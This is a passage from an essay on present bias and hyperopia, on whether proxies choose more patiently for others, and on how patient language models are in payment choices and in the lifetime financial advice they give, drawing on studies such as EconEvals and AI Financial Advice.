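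Ordinary present bias can produce this kind of reversal if guilt comes before pleasure. Suppose booking a massage brings a user 3 units of guilt at once and 5 units of enjoyment the following week. With a β of 1/2, booking it next month is worth ½ × (5 − 3) = 1 to her, but booking it today is worth 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. The formula fits the lottery only loosely, because neither draw was immediate. Kivetz and Simonson think remote prizes feel more abstract, which makes luxury easier to justify. In line with this, 36 percent chose a European holiday over cash when the odds of winning were one in a million, compared with 13 percent when they were one in 50.

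In these experiments, the planner wanted more fun than the chooser allowed. That supports serving the planner, as long as the assistant doesn't assume planners always want restraint.

### Regret after a week and after five years

The evidence that plans themselves are too strict comes mainly from studies of regret. *Repenting Hyperopia* (Kivetz and Keinan, 2006) argues that guilt about indulging fades with time, while the feeling of having missed out grows. In one experiment, described in the working-paper version, 63 travellers and park visitors each recalled a time when they had to choose between work and pleasure, then rated their present regret from 1 (none) to 7 (a lot).

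| What they had chosen | Regret if it was last week | Regret if it was at least five years ago |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Pleasure | 2.2 | 1.4 |

In another experiment, 69 students thought about a winter break. Those looking back a week mostly wished they had studied, worked or saved more, while those looking back a year mostly wished they had enjoyed themselves, travelled or spent more. The wish to have indulged was even stronger among 24 alumni looking back 40 years.

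*Remedying Hyperopia* (Keinan and Kivetz, 2008) tested whether imagining such regret in advance changes what people choose. Keinan and Kivetz offered 122 students a lottery ticket for either a $30 drugstore voucher or a year's subscription to an entertainment magazine. Before choosing, some students predicted which prize they would regret more the next day, in ten years, or with no time specified.

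| Question before choosing | Chose the magazine |
|---|---|
| Regret in ten years | 68% |
| Regret tomorrow | 34% |
| Regret at an unspecified time | 38% |
| No question | 40% |

The effect also carried over to shopping. Researchers put similar questions to 57 people on a bus to a shopping mall. Things they wanted but didn't need made up 43 percent of the items bought by those asked about ten years later, compared with 26 percent for those asked about the next day. In a study of 74 students over Thanksgiving, those who imagined looking back from 40 years later spent an average of $134, compared with $93 for those who imagined doing so the following week. That difference was not statistically significant, but two judges who didn't know the hypothesis rated the first group's purchases as more pleasurable.

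### How far to trust the later feeling

The groups were small, and each person looked back over only one span of time, so the data don't show whether any individual's regrets changed. People may also have remembered selectively. Someone who recalls choosing pleasure five years ago is likely to think of a wonderful trip because she has forgotten the dull parties. And regret about distant work was only moderate, averaging 3.4 out of 7.

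A partial replication gave weaker support. For her diploma thesis, *Let Your Older Self Decide*, Kastner (2014) repeated the lottery online with a concert voucher instead of the magazine and got usable answers from 81 of 145 participants. People asked the ten-year question were more likely to choose the concert than people asked no question, but not significantly more likely than people asked about the next day. The second comparison matters more because it separates the effect of distance in time from the effect of thinking about regret at all. The ten-year group did favour the concert more than either of the other groups when participants rated how attractive the prizes were.

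A rival explanation comes from *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* (Gilovich and Medvec, 1994), which found that people regret things they did more in the short run and things they left undone more in the long run. If going to a party counts as doing something and staying at work as doing nothing, the hyperopia results could be an example of that pattern. Keinan and Kivetz answer with their Thanksgiving study, which asked only about things left undone. If inaction were the whole explanation, students should have expected to regret both missed fun and missed work more as the imagined distance grew. They expected to regret missed fun more (2.8 against 2.3 on a five-point scale) but missed work less (2.2 against 2.9).

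The older finding has replicated only in part. Yeung (2021), in *Revisiting the temporal pattern of regret in action and inaction*, repeated several of the experiments with 988 people. According to the entry on *The temporal pattern to the experience of regret* in FORRT's database of replications, three of the experiments showed the pattern again, with weaker effects, and one did not. The experiment that failed to replicate relied on people's memories of their own decisions, as the study of work and pleasure did.

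Even if regret does change in this way, the later feeling may not be the right one. It has a clear advantage over next-day regret, because after five years both the pleasure and the costs of an indulgence are usually in the past. But by then a person may take the benefits of her work for granted. The alumni who wished they had relaxed more had all graduated, and the researchers recruited them at a reunion, so the sample left out anyone who enjoyed her winter break, failed her exams and never graduated.

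Looking back from many years later also favours whatever is memorable. Suppose a drugstore voucher brings 10 units of benefit through small conveniences that are soon forgotten, while a concert brings 8, including 3 from remembering it years later. The voucher is better overall, but someone asked to imagine her feelings in ten years may compare the concert's 3 units with the voucher's zero and choose the concert.

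Keinan and Kivetz's best argument for the distant view is that it shows how choices add up. Missing one holiday does little harm because there will be another next year, but the same is true every year. An assistant can make this point without asking anyone to imagine being old. It can tell its user that she has cancelled four summer holidays in a row and ask whether she wants to spend the next four summers the same way. The question resembles Ainslie's bundles, but here it favours the holiday. It may be especially useful to someone who keeps a rigid rule because she fears the consequences of a single exception.

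The lottery results also show how an assistant could steer its user through the questions it asks. The share of students who chose the magazine was twice as high with the ten-year question as with the question about tomorrow. A shop's assistant could increase sales by asking customers about their distant regrets, and a savings app could reduce spending by asking about tomorrow's. Both could claim to be helping the customer reflect. An assistant with no stake in the answer should ask about both dates.

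### Pleasures people put off

Some people who seem hyperopic are only procrastinating. In *Procrastination of enjoyable experiences*, Shu and Gneezy (2010) studied why people delay things they want to do. In one experiment, described by SmartCompany, they handed out vouchers for a pastry and coffee that were valid for either three weeks or two months. People with the longer period thought they were more likely to use theirs. But people given more time for an enjoyable task "are actually less likely" to do it, according to a passage from the research quoted in Gift Shop Magazine (2009).

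Present bias can explain this if the enjoyment requires a small effort first. Suppose a user has a voucher for a massage that she must book a week ahead. Booking takes 2 units of effort, the massage is worth 5 and β is ½. Booking today is worth ½ × 5 − 2 = 0.5 to her, but booking next week seems better, at ½ × (5 − 2) = 1.5. If she is naive, she waits until the final week. If she also has a 10 percent chance of losing the voucher each week, her chance of using it is 81 percent when it lasts three weeks but only 48 percent when it lasts eight.

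This user doesn't feel guilty about massages, and her planner wants one, so the assistant can book it. Forgetfulness could produce the same delays. Taubinsky (2014), in *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics*, shows that inattention can affect how the length of a deadline changes people's chances of finishing a task. If she is just forgetting to book, a reminder may be enough.

People also put off pleasures while they wait for a good enough occasion. Shu told Marketplace (2010), an American radio programme, that she saves fine wine she receives as a gift. She also said people are more inclined to hold on to a $100 gift card than a $25 one. According to an account of her research in UCLA Anderson Review, people delay gratification too much once they have labelled something as special. The mistake here may well be the planner's, because someone who saves a bottle until it spoils does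 so in expectation of a better occasion, not by giving in to temptation.

The clearest evidence of a planner's mistake concerns the order of work and leisure. *Worth the Wait?* reports that people prefer to finish their work first because they think unfinished work will spoil their fun. In experiments, participants expected to enjoy a game less before a laborious task than after it, and a massage less before exams than after them, but they enjoyed both about equally either way. This is a mistake whether the early or the late feeling deserves more authority, because the participants predicted their own enjoyment wrongly.

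A user who plans on Sunday to write her report before seeing a film may be making the same error. If she thinks the film would be worth only 3 with the report unfinished, when it would be worth 6, she undervalues a free Saturday. The report may still be worth writing first, since seeing the film won't help her meet a deadline. But if she has time for both, the assistant has less reason to insist on that order.

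### Savings that retired people don't spend

Hyperopia could do the most harm in retirement. Many retired people spend their savings slowly, and some die with much of the money untouched. If people saved only to spend later in life, they should run their savings down as they age. A retiree who can't bring herself to spend may miss trips that she will soon be too frail to take.

But she may want to leave the money to her children, or keep it for medical bills and care. Suppose every retiree in a group holds $200,000 in reserve and has a one in four chance of needing care that costs that much. About three-quarters of them will never touch the money, though all had a good reason to keep it. An economist who saw only their final bank balances might conclude that most had been too frugal. The motives also overlap, because money that a retiree doesn't need for care goes to her heirs.

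If a user has saved $500,000 and thinks $200,000 would cover both her care and the inheritance she wants to leave, an assistant can reasonably ask what the other $300,000 is for. She might be afraid of outliving her money, or she might never have got used to spending it. A fixed rule, such as withdrawing 4 percent a year, doesn't take her reason into account.

### Watching for both mistakes

Haws and Poynor (2008), in *Seize the Day! Encouraging Indulgence for the Hyperopic Consumer*, developed a questionnaire that measures hyperopia, an aversion to indulgence. In three studies, they found that hyperopia and high self-control were distinct traits. A disciplined user may, for example, save a third of her salary and still take every day of her leave.

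Hyperopic people may not care about the future more than others do. *A Motivational Approach to Hyperopia*, a master's thesis by Hietanen (2025), surveyed 439 Finnish students. The more hyperopic ones tended to feel less connected to their future selves and to have more fragile self-esteem. The survey can't show what causes what, but it suggests that some people refuse pleasures to protect their opinion of themselves. Telling such a user that she can afford a holiday might not help much, because lack of money isn't what stops her from taking one.

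An assistant that took both kinds of mistake seriously would notice a user who had taken only two of her 25 days of leave as readily as one who had saved nothing. It would ask before drawing conclusions, because some people like their work and don't miss the holidays. If she said she wanted a break but never got round to arranging one, it could offer to book one. If she said she always cancelled, it could offer to hold her to the booking, on the same terms as any other limit she set in advance.

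The assistant should be as willing to question a user's plan as her departures from it. A user who planned on Sunday to spend Saturday working on a report might later ask for the day off to see a film. If she has already postponed the report three times, the assistant has some reason to object. If she has worked the last ten Saturdays, it might do better to ask whether her plan was too strict.

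## Are people more patient when they choose for someone else?

An assistant that orders its user's lunch or plans her week is choosing for someone else. People who don't trust their own self-control sometimes ask friends to choose for them. *Discounting for You, Me and We* (Shapiro, 2010) quotes a list of Schelling's remedies for poor self-control that includes "order each other's lunches". A friend who won't eat the dessert should find it easier to leave it off the order. If so, handing a decision to a proxy (anyone who chooses for another person) already favours the planner.

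Researchers have compared the choices people make for themselves with those they make for others. Many of the experiments found that people were more patient when choosing for others, but some found no difference and a few found that people were less patient.

### Why a proxy might be more patient

One explanation is that people don't crave someone else's reward. Suppose a user can have something worth 10 to her today or something worth 12 in a week, and her β is 0.8. The later reward feels like 9.6 to her, so she takes the 10. A friend choosing for her feels no temptation, compares 10 with 12, and waits. If both rewards were a week further away, the user would wait too. On this account, she and her friend should disagree only when one of the options is immediate.

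Another explanation is psychological distance. According to Shapiro, earlier research by Pronin and colleagues suggested that people choose for others in the present much as they choose for themselves in the future. If this explanation is right, people should be more patient when choosing for strangers than for friends.

A proxy may also want to look responsible. That could make her more patient than the user's planning self, even when no outcome is immediate. This would be a problem for an assistant that imitated her, because it would add patience the user had never shown.

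### Choosing money for others

Albrecht, Volz and colleagues (2011), in *What Is for Me Is Not for You*, used brain scans to test whether immediate rewards tempt people less when they choose for someone else. Brain areas that respond to rewards were more active when one of the options was immediate, but only when people chose for themselves. People also chose more patiently for someone else.

The scans fit the first explanation, but a proxy could be more patient about all delays, including those that start next month, without being less present-biased. According to *Is Generosity Time-Inconsistent?* (Kölle and Wenner, 2021), the experiment found no overall difference in present bias.

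Shapiro's own experiment had 176 participants, mostly low-income women in Ahmedabad, India. They chose between a payment of 10 to 100 rupees and a larger one that came one or four weeks later, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a randomly selected partner. Each participant received the payment from one of the choices. On average, they valued money a week later at about 83 percent of the same sum now. The figure was about 2 percentage points higher when they chose for a partner, and the gap was clearest when one payment was immediate. However, the difference in present bias was again not statistically significant.

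Groups of four who had to agree on one choice for everyone were about 4 points more patient than individuals. Shapiro suggests that each member feels tempted only by her own payment, but wants the others to do what is good for them. In 10 percent of the questions put to pairs, the pair chose more patiently than either member had alone. A couple planning their savings might therefore do better to instruct an assistant together than separately.

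Other studies used more distant recipients. In *Discounting for personal and social payments*, Howard (2013) found that people discounted payments to a charity less than payments to themselves. In *Decisions for Others Become Less Impulsive the Further Away They Are*, Ziegler and Tunney (2012) asked 70 British students 450 questions, such as whether their mother should accept $500 now or wait six months for $1,000. The other recipients included siblings, aunts, cousins, a best friend and a stranger. Students were least patient for themselves and most patient for strangers. They chose for a best friend much as they chose for themselves, although a best friend, like a stranger, is not a relative.

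That pattern supports the idea that distance matters, and Ziegler and Tunney attribute it to weaker empathy with strangers. But the money was imaginary, and the students were asked what someone "should" do, which invites advice. They may have thought that strangers ought to wait without being willing to make them wait.

### Choosing work for others

Cheung and colleagues found that people show so little present bias about money that a reduction would be hard to detect. Kölle and Wenner therefore studied choices about work. As in *Working Over Time*, people divided tasks between two dates, first in advance and again when some of the work was due.

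The 240 participants had to turn eight-letter strings into numbers, at a little over half a minute per string. They made each choice once for themselves and once for another participant.

When people chose for themselves, they planned 4.9 percent more work for the earlier date than they accepted when it came. When they chose for the other person, the difference was 1.2 percent. Kölle and Wenner estimate a β of about 0.91 for one's own work and 0.97 for someone else's, and they couldn't distinguish the second estimate from no bias. If a task brings a later benefit of 100, a person could lose at most about 9 from present-biased delay when she decides for herself, and about 3 when someone else decides for her.

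The advantage disappeared when the choice also affected the proxy's own work. In another part of the experiment, participants divided tasks between themselves and the other person. Someone who is more biased about her own work than about the other person's would be expected to promise to do a generous share, then push tasks onto the other person when the day comes. On average, people didn't do this, and their β for others no longer differed from their β for themselves. A person's bias in one kind of decision also didn't predict her bias in the other, so someone who is patient on another person's behalf in one setting may not be in another.

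De Oliveira and Jacobson (2021) found the opposite in *(Im)patience by proxy*. They recruited 220 American students in pairs of friends and had them divide time spent copying out passages between that day and a session six weeks later. Each student chose for themselves and for either their friend or a stranger, at several exchange rates between minutes of work now and minutes later.

Students who knew nothing about the other person's patience assigned that person 2.1 fewer minutes of work on the first day than they assigned themselves. The difference was 1.4 minutes for friends and 2.8 for strangers. At an exchange rate of two later minutes for each minute now, postponing 2.8 minutes adds 5.6 minutes of copying six weeks later.

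De Oliveira and Jacobson think these students meant well but misjudged the other person. Students tended to believe that others were less patient than themselves, and apparently chose the delay they thought the other person wanted. In a second version, each student first saw how patient the other person claimed to be. The gap then fell to almost zero for friends but barely changed for strangers. This is suggestive at best, because the fall could easily have been chance and the two versions used different students, more than a year apart.

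Students may also have failed to consider how busy the other person would be. When each minute of work now replaced one minute later, they did about 39 of their own 60 minutes on the first day, perhaps because they feared having less time in six weeks. A proxy who can't see the other person's calendar, as an assistant usually can, has less reason to schedule that person's work early.

### When choosing for others has a price

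In most of these experiments, people gave up nothing when they chose for someone else, so they had little reason to choose carefully. Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026), in *I Choose For You*, made the choices costly for 267 American adults.

For each participant, they first found two payments, one today and one in a week, that she considered equally good for herself. For the typical participant, these were $16.50 today and $19.75 in a week. They then multiplied both payments by one and a half and asked each participant how much of her own money she would give up for another person to receive the immediate payment, and how much for that person to receive the delayed one. If she would give up more for the immediate payment, she was less patient for the other person than for herself.

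With a one-week delay, 24 percent of participants were less patient for the other person than for themselves, 33 percent were more patient and 42 percent were equally patient. With a two-week delay, the first two groups were almost equal in size. These figures leave out people who cared only about their own money.

But when Agranov and colleagues fitted a formula to all the answers, they estimated a daily discount factor of 0.98 for one's own money and 0.95 for another person's. A two-week delay would then reduce a payment to about 75 percent of its value for oneself and 49 percent for someone else. A gap this large is hard to reconcile with the even split between participants. The formula has no separate term for how much people care about the other person, so some of the participants' indifference to a stranger may appear as impatience.

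When the same people made choices for others at no cost to themselves, the average discount factor was 0.98 for both. This version is closer to an assistant's position, because an assistant gives up nothing when it chooses for its user. However, Agranov and colleagues found that the costly choices were more consistent and better predicted other decisions.

| Study | Chose for | Reward or cost | Patience compared with choosing for oneself |
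|---|---|---|---|
| Albrecht and colleagues | An unknown person | Money | Higher |
| Shapiro | A random partner | Money | Slightly higher |
| Howard | A charity | Money | Higher |
| Ziegler and Tunney | Relatives, a friend, a stranger | Imaginary money | Higher, especially for strangers; similar for best friends |
| Kölle and Wenner | Another participant | Work | Higher, through less present bias |
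| De Oliveira and Jacobson | A friend or a stranger | Work | Lower without information |
| Agranov and colleagues, costly choices | A stranger | Money | Lower on average; mixed by head count |
| Agranov and colleagues, free choices | A stranger | Money | Same on average |

De Oliveira and Jacobson also cite two studies by Rong and colleagues that found no difference when people chose money for a spouse or a stranger. Research on risk also gave no clear answer, so in *Do our risk preferences change when we make decisions for others?*, Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney pooled 78 results from 49 studies.

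Carelessness could produce some of the disagreement. Suppose someone picks the later reward 30 percent of the time for herself, and chooses the same way for a stranger except in a fifth of decisions, which she makes at random. Her share of later rewards rises to 34 percent, so she looks more patient even though her attitude to waiting hasn't changed. With the same carelessness, someone who starts at 70 percent falls to 66 and looks less patient.

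There is little evidence about food and other immediate pleasures, where present bias is strongest. De Oliveira and Jacobson mention an experiment by Lusk and colleagues in which people sometimes chose a healthier snack for others than for themselves. But they may simply have cared less about how the other person's snack tasted.

### Less biased or less sympathetic?

A patient proxy may be correcting the user's bias or failing to feel what she feels. In the report example, where the later benefit is 10 and the free Saturday is worth 6, a proxy who isn't tempted tells the user to work, which leaves her 4 better off by the planner's standard. If she is exhausted and the free day is worth 12, a proxy who doesn't feel her exhaustion still values the day at 6 and tells her to work, which leaves her 2 worse off.

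A proxy who only removes the user's present bias and one who undervalues her pleasures would look equally patient in an experiment, but choices made in advance can separate them. The first should agree with the user's own plans, while the second should be stricter than those plans. Kölle and Wenner's result looks more like a correction of present bias, because they found a difference in present bias but, according to de Oliveira and Jacobson, no reliable difference in ordinary discounting.

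That result is for a dull task that all the participants had tried. A proxy is more likely to misjudge pain, hunger or craving, because people tend to underestimate these when they aren't feeling them. Ziegler and Tunney similarly argue that a doctor may make medical decisions more impartially than a close relative, but that it is a value judgement whether economic gain should outweigh a person's satisfaction with the outcome.

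### What the recipient wants

Evidence about whether people want a proxy's choice or their own is mostly indirect. De Oliveira and Jacobson treat what people choose for themselves as what they want, and conclude that uninformed proxies serve them badly. That standard favors the momentary chooser, because a proxy who chooses differently from a present-biased user may be choosing what her planner would want.

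Schelling's examples suggest that some people do want this. Kölle and Wenner mention drinkers who give someone else their car keys and gamblers who tell friends not to lend them money. But these people pick the friend and the occasion, and they have to trust the friend to do the right thing. Their requests don't show that they would want a friend to plan their meals.

A direct test would be to ask recipients who should decide, both a week ahead and on the day. If most wanted the proxy to decide when asked a week ahead but wanted to decide for themselves on the day, delegation would be another kind of commitment device. If they wanted to decide for themselves both times, the proxy would be imposing extra patience on them.

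### From human proxies to software

An assistant feels no hunger when it orders lunch, so the first explanation for a proxy's patience applies to it fully. But how much weight it gives to the future depends on its training and instructions, not on the absence of craving.

A language model's training data includes many examples of people telling others what they should do, as Ziegler and Tunney's students did. People who rate a model's answers to strangers' questions are also judging for someone else. If these raters resemble Ziegler and Tunney's students, they may teach the model to recommend waiting more often than users would choose to wait. If they resemble de Oliveira and Jacobson's students, they may teach it to offer delays because they assume other people want to procrastinate. Researchers can measure the result by having models choose for a user between $100 now and more later, as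 *EconEvals* (2025) does.

The user's own instructions could matter more. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026), 296 people chose between lotteries, wrote a description of their preferences for an AI agent that would predict their choices, and decided what kind of information to give it. A written description and a record of past choices are two ways of conveying the same tastes when the choices concern risk, but they may reflect different selves when the choices concern time. A user who writes on Sunday that she wants to save for a holiday is giving the planner's view, while her record of purchases shows what she did when she was tempted.

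The experiment scored each agent by how well it predicted the person's own choices. If the same test were used for decisions about time, an agent that had learned to copy its user's present bias would score higher than one that had not.

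## How patient are language models, and what do they advise?

An assistant that chooses for its user, or advises her, has to weigh sooner benefits against later ones, even if nobody has told it how. Researchers have measured how language models do this, but a model's own choices may differ from its advice, and people may ignore that advice. For example, a model can look impatient when it picks between two payments and still advise people to save a great deal.

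### One hundred dollars now or more later

Early models looked very impatient. Goli and Singh (2023), in *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?*, told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to answer as survey participants and offered them 1,000 tokens in a month or a larger number later. GPT-3.5 was no more likely to wait for 200 percent annual interest than for 5 percent. GPT-4 responded only weakly to the interest rate. In a version that used dollars, its choices implied a yearly discount rate of 119 percent, so it treated a dollar a year later as worth about 46 cents. Comparable studies of people, also in dollars, had found rates between 4 and 30 percent.

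The earlier reward was always a month away, so the experiment measured ordinary impatience rather than present bias. The results also depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 percent of the time in Malay but 4.9 percent of the time in Russian. It became more patient when it had to explain its reasoning before answering, though its discount rate stayed above 100 percent in many languages.

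Later models look quite different. *EconEvals* had 16 models released between May 2024 and November 2025 choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, a year or five years. It varied the later sum in small steps, asked each question 20 times and swapped the order of the options half the time. It then worked out the yearly interest rate that best fitted each model's answers. A model with a rate of 5 percent, for example, takes $100 now over $104 in a year but waits for $106.

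The rates ranged from 3.8 percent for GPT-5 mini to 11.4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 14 of the 16 models had rates of 7.5 percent or less. The table shows roughly how much five of them required in place of $100 now.

| Model | Overall yearly rate | In one month | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $100.40 | $103 | $122 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $100.50 | $105 | $128 |
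| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $100.50 | $105 | $134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11.3% | $102.10 | $113 | $157 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $101.00 | $110 | $188 |

Some of the change since 2023 may come from the role the models were given. GPT-4 answered as if it were a person with its own money, whereas the later models chose for somebody else. People, too, are often more patient when choosing for others.

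Low discount rates for money also don't show that a model is patient about anything else. If a user can earn 5 percent on her savings, she should choose $100 now over $104 in a year, but wait for $106, however impatient she is, because she can borrow or save to spend the money when she likes. GPT-5's answers fit this calculation, but they are little evidence of whether it would tell her to write a report or see a film on a free Saturday, because she can't save or borrow free time.

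Gemini 3 Pro comes closest to the human pattern. Its implied yearly rate was 24.8 percent for a delay of one month and 9.0 percent for five years, and a present-biased person's rate also falls as the delay grows. But the bias would be tiny, since a β of 0.987 and a yearly δ of 0.916 would produce almost exactly the sums it required at both delays. The one-month rate looks high only because a $2 difference over one month is large when expressed as a yearly rate.

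*EconEvals* suggests that the nuisance of waiting for a payment is another reason. In one answer, Gemini 3 Pro turned down $105 in a month partly because keeping track of a future payment was more trouble than $5 was worth. Larger sums would help separate the two explanations. If the user could have $10,000 now, a β of 0.987 would add about $130 to the sum required later, but the nuisance should still add only a few dollars.

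### Choices that change with the question

Every language model and persona tested by Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) discounted future money less steeply than people do, at rates three to eight times lower. Their paper, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire with 27 choices between a smaller sum today and a larger one later. They scored the answers with Ainslie's formula, in which k measures how steeply someone discounts each day of delay. People in an earlier study had a k of about 0.013, so they would need $139 in 30 days to give up $100 today. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, had a k of 0.0025, which is equivalent to $107.50. Versions of Gemini and Claude had a k of 0.0016, equivalent to about $105.

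The researchers then tried a second method on the Qwen models. For each of the 27 questions, they adjusted the later sum until the model changed its answer. By this method, Qwen3-4B had an average k of 0.076 and a median of 0.018, both higher than the human figure. The model was therefore less patient than people on this test after being more patient on the first, although both tests started from the same questions.

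Asking Qwen3-4B to explain itself before choosing made the results worse, and the researchers couldn't find a switching point for 17 of the 27 questions. It chose $31 today over $620 in a week because the money "can be useful for immediate needs or opportunities". In another case, it gave reasons for taking the money today, but its final answer was to wait. Real heroin patients are less willing to wait than other people, but when a larger version, Qwen3-8B, played the part of one, it chose to wait 117 days for $54 that it could have had at once, on the grounds that waiting might help with impulse control.

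Another test gave 30 models a deadline and a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. In the cases that mattered, the deadline was one to five years away, so only the $20,000 could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B picked the larger sum about half the time, depending mainly on which option came first in the question. Several of the most capable models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly in at least 95 percent of cases. An assistant that failed this test would be dangerous with a user's savings, however patient it was on average, because it could tie up money she needed for a deposit next year.

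Telling an assistant how patient to be may not work. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models by instructing them to be either "future-oriented" or "present-oriented" and then offering them choices such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks. Only two models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini, clearly shifted in the instructed direction. Some, including GPT-4o, became less patient when told to be future-oriented. The two responsive models also became more patient when playing a finance minister and less patient when imagining living through a disaster. Saying that the person lived in Iran, Europe or the United States made no consistent difference.

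The stakes were too small to tell us much about serious decisions, and most of the models were weak by later standards. Precise instructions seem to work much better than vague ones. *EconEvals* included a control experiment in which models were told which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, and the 15 models tested made the correct choice at least 94 percent of the time. Adding one of 36 names for the user hardly changed the rate a model applied by default. So a capable model can apply the user's rate if it is told what that rate is, and otherwise uses its own.

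In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) put models in the position of a job seeker who receives one offer at a time and must accept it or keep looking. A patient job seeker holds out for a better wage, so the offers she rejects reveal her discount factor. Cook and colleagues could estimate discount factors for the models, but the models' answers fitted a consistent set of preferences less well than their answers in simple games about dividing money. They call these preferences "more fragile". Planning a user's week is more like looking for a job than choosing between two payments, because each decision changes what she can do next.

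Better models won't necessarily be more rational. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models from the period of GPT-4 and Claude 3 on classic questions from psychology. The larger and more advanced models made fewer mistakes about facts and probabilities. But on questions about preferences, many of them concerning risk, their answers were more like those of ordinary people, including the inconsistencies. Bini and colleagues suspect that training on human ratings is partly responsible. Telling the models to think like a rational investor helped only modestly.

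Developers can also change a model's patience by altering its internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found a pattern in Qwen3-4B's activity that distinguished short-term from long-term answers. Adding this pattern while the model ran multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. Subtracting it lowered those odds, and very strong settings damaged the writing. They call the evidence suggestive, and it comes from one small model. If the method works on larger models, a company could make its assistant more or less patient without changing any instruction that a user might ask to see.

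### A lifetime of following the advice

People usually ask a model for financial advice and then decide for themselves. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) studied this advice in *AI Financial Advice*. They asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances and write requests for advice on spending and investing, and kept the requests of 952. They then simulated 1,000 lives from age 22, with realistic wages, spells of unemployment and investment returns. Each year, every simulated person received a request written by someone of similar age, income and employment status, with the numbers changed to fit. GPT-5.2 answered the request, a second model turned the answer into dollar amounts, and the simulated person followed the advice exactly.

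One of the requests came from a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more but wrote that they "actually struggle to justify spending". The simulation assigned this request to a 26-year-old with $24,380 in savings and an after-tax income of $62,223 a year. GPT-5.2 suggested putting $300 to $600 a month into a separate account for fun, with a rule that the money had to be spent or put towards something bigger. It also recommended an emergency fund and automatic investments on every payday. The advice amounted to spending $44,378 that year and saving $17,845, or 29 percent of take-home pay. It addressed the writer's difficulty enjoying money but still included a saving rate that most people would find demanding.

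Most of the people surveyed would probably be better off following the advice. In every age group, more than 20 percent had less than $10,000 in savings and investments. In the simulation, nearly everyone had more than that by age 30. The simulated people also held a sensible mix of investments and had over $1 million on average by retirement.

To measure how patient GPT-5.2's advice was, Choukhmane and colleagues worked out the discount factor that would lead a consistent person to save as much as the model recommended. They repeated this with two other models, and with a structured request of their own that listed all the relevant facts and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in lifetime planning.

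| Source of the advice | Yearly δ | Weight on enjoyment 40 years away, compared with now |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, ordinary requests | 1.034 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary requests | 1.054 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ordinary requests | 1.032 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.2, structured request | 0.990 | 0.67 |

A δ above 1 is odd because it means caring more about an experience the later it comes. A person with a δ of 1.034 would count a holiday at 65 as almost four times as important as an equally enjoyable one at 25. People have good reasons to save without this preference, because savings earn interest, incomes fall in retirement and jobs can disappear. The calculation already allows for these reasons, so the high δ means they don't fully explain the amount of saving.

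This goes further than the long-run criterion, which leaves δ unchanged. Even a planner who cared equally about every year of her life (a δ of 1) would, by her own standards, give up too much while she was young if she followed the ordinary advice from any of the three models.

The results also show why a model's choices are a poor guide to its advice. Gemini 3 Pro was among the least patient models when it chose between payments, but Gemini 3 Flash gave the most patient advice. These are different models, so the contrast may not hold within either one. Even if it did, the impatient choices would be consistent with the patient advice. A person who wants to spend the same amount every year still has reason to demand 5 percent interest before accepting a delayed payment if her savings would earn that much.

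### Why is the advice so patient?

The simplest explanation is that the models rely on rules of thumb. Of the saving rates GPT-5.2 recommended, 31 percent were multiples of 10 percent. It mentioned emergency savings or other ready cash in 84 percent of its answers, although only 6 percent of people had mentioned them. More than 98 percent of the retirement withdrawals it recommended were 4 percent of savings or less, in line with a rule many financial advisers use. A consistent person with the estimated preferences would almost never withdraw so little.

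That withdrawal rule can't explain the high δ by itself, because Choukhmane and colleagues estimated δ from how much people had saved while they were still working. A tendency to recommend that workers save 15 or 20 percent of their income, whatever they already have, would explain it better. The structured request supports this interpretation, since it reduced both the round numbers and δ. Adding the missing facts about each person to the ordinary requests also reduced the round numbers, but it hardly changed the pattern of spending over a lifetime, so GPT-5.2 could apparently plan better than usual only when the request was written in an economist's terms.

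The rules also fail when they are supposed to help. When a simulated person lost her job and her income fell by about half, GPT-5.2 recommended cutting her spending by a similar proportion, even though she had savings she could have used. A planner who builds an emergency fund presumably wants to spend it in an emergency, so this advice serves her no better than it serves the momentary chooser.

Choukhmane and colleagues also consider paternalism. An adviser may set a high target because it expects people to fall short. If it thinks a user should save 15 percent of her income but expects her to save only three-quarters of whatever it recommends, it should recommend 20 percent. This would be reasonable for a typical present-biased user, but one who followed the advice exactly would save a third too much. It would also mislead her about what the adviser thought best. The study doesn't show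 that the models adjust their advice in this way. The fall in δ with the structured request is slight evidence that they don't, although a model might also have treated that request as an exercise in which nobody would fall short.

Heavy saving would look less strange if users wanted to leave money to their children or feared the cost of care in old age. But people rarely mentioned inheritance in their requests, and a human adviser would normally ask about it before planning for it. If the models' plans include saving for heirs by default, those plans serve a goal that the user may not have.

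I find rules of thumb the most convincing of these explanations, 

because they also account for the round numbers and the odd advice after a job loss. Popular financial advice aims at people who save too little, and a model that repeats it to everyone will sound like a strict planner. For a user who already saves too much, the same advice could strengthen her hyperopia.

### Who is asking, and how often

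The advice depends on what the user writes. GPT-5.2 recommended saving about 10 percentage points less of income when requests mentioned financial hardship, and about 4 points more when they mentioned inflation or a possible recession. Both responses are sensible. But requests from people who had never used AI for financial advice also led to lower saving, and left the simulated people with 5.7 percent less wealth at age 60. These people worded their requests differently, but probably didn't intend to ask for a different plan.

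A user may also write differently on different days. On Sunday she might ask how to save for a house, and on Saturday, outside a shop, whether she can afford a coat. The study didn't compare requests that the same person wrote in different moods, so it doesn't show how much the advice would change depending on whether she was planning or choosing in the moment.

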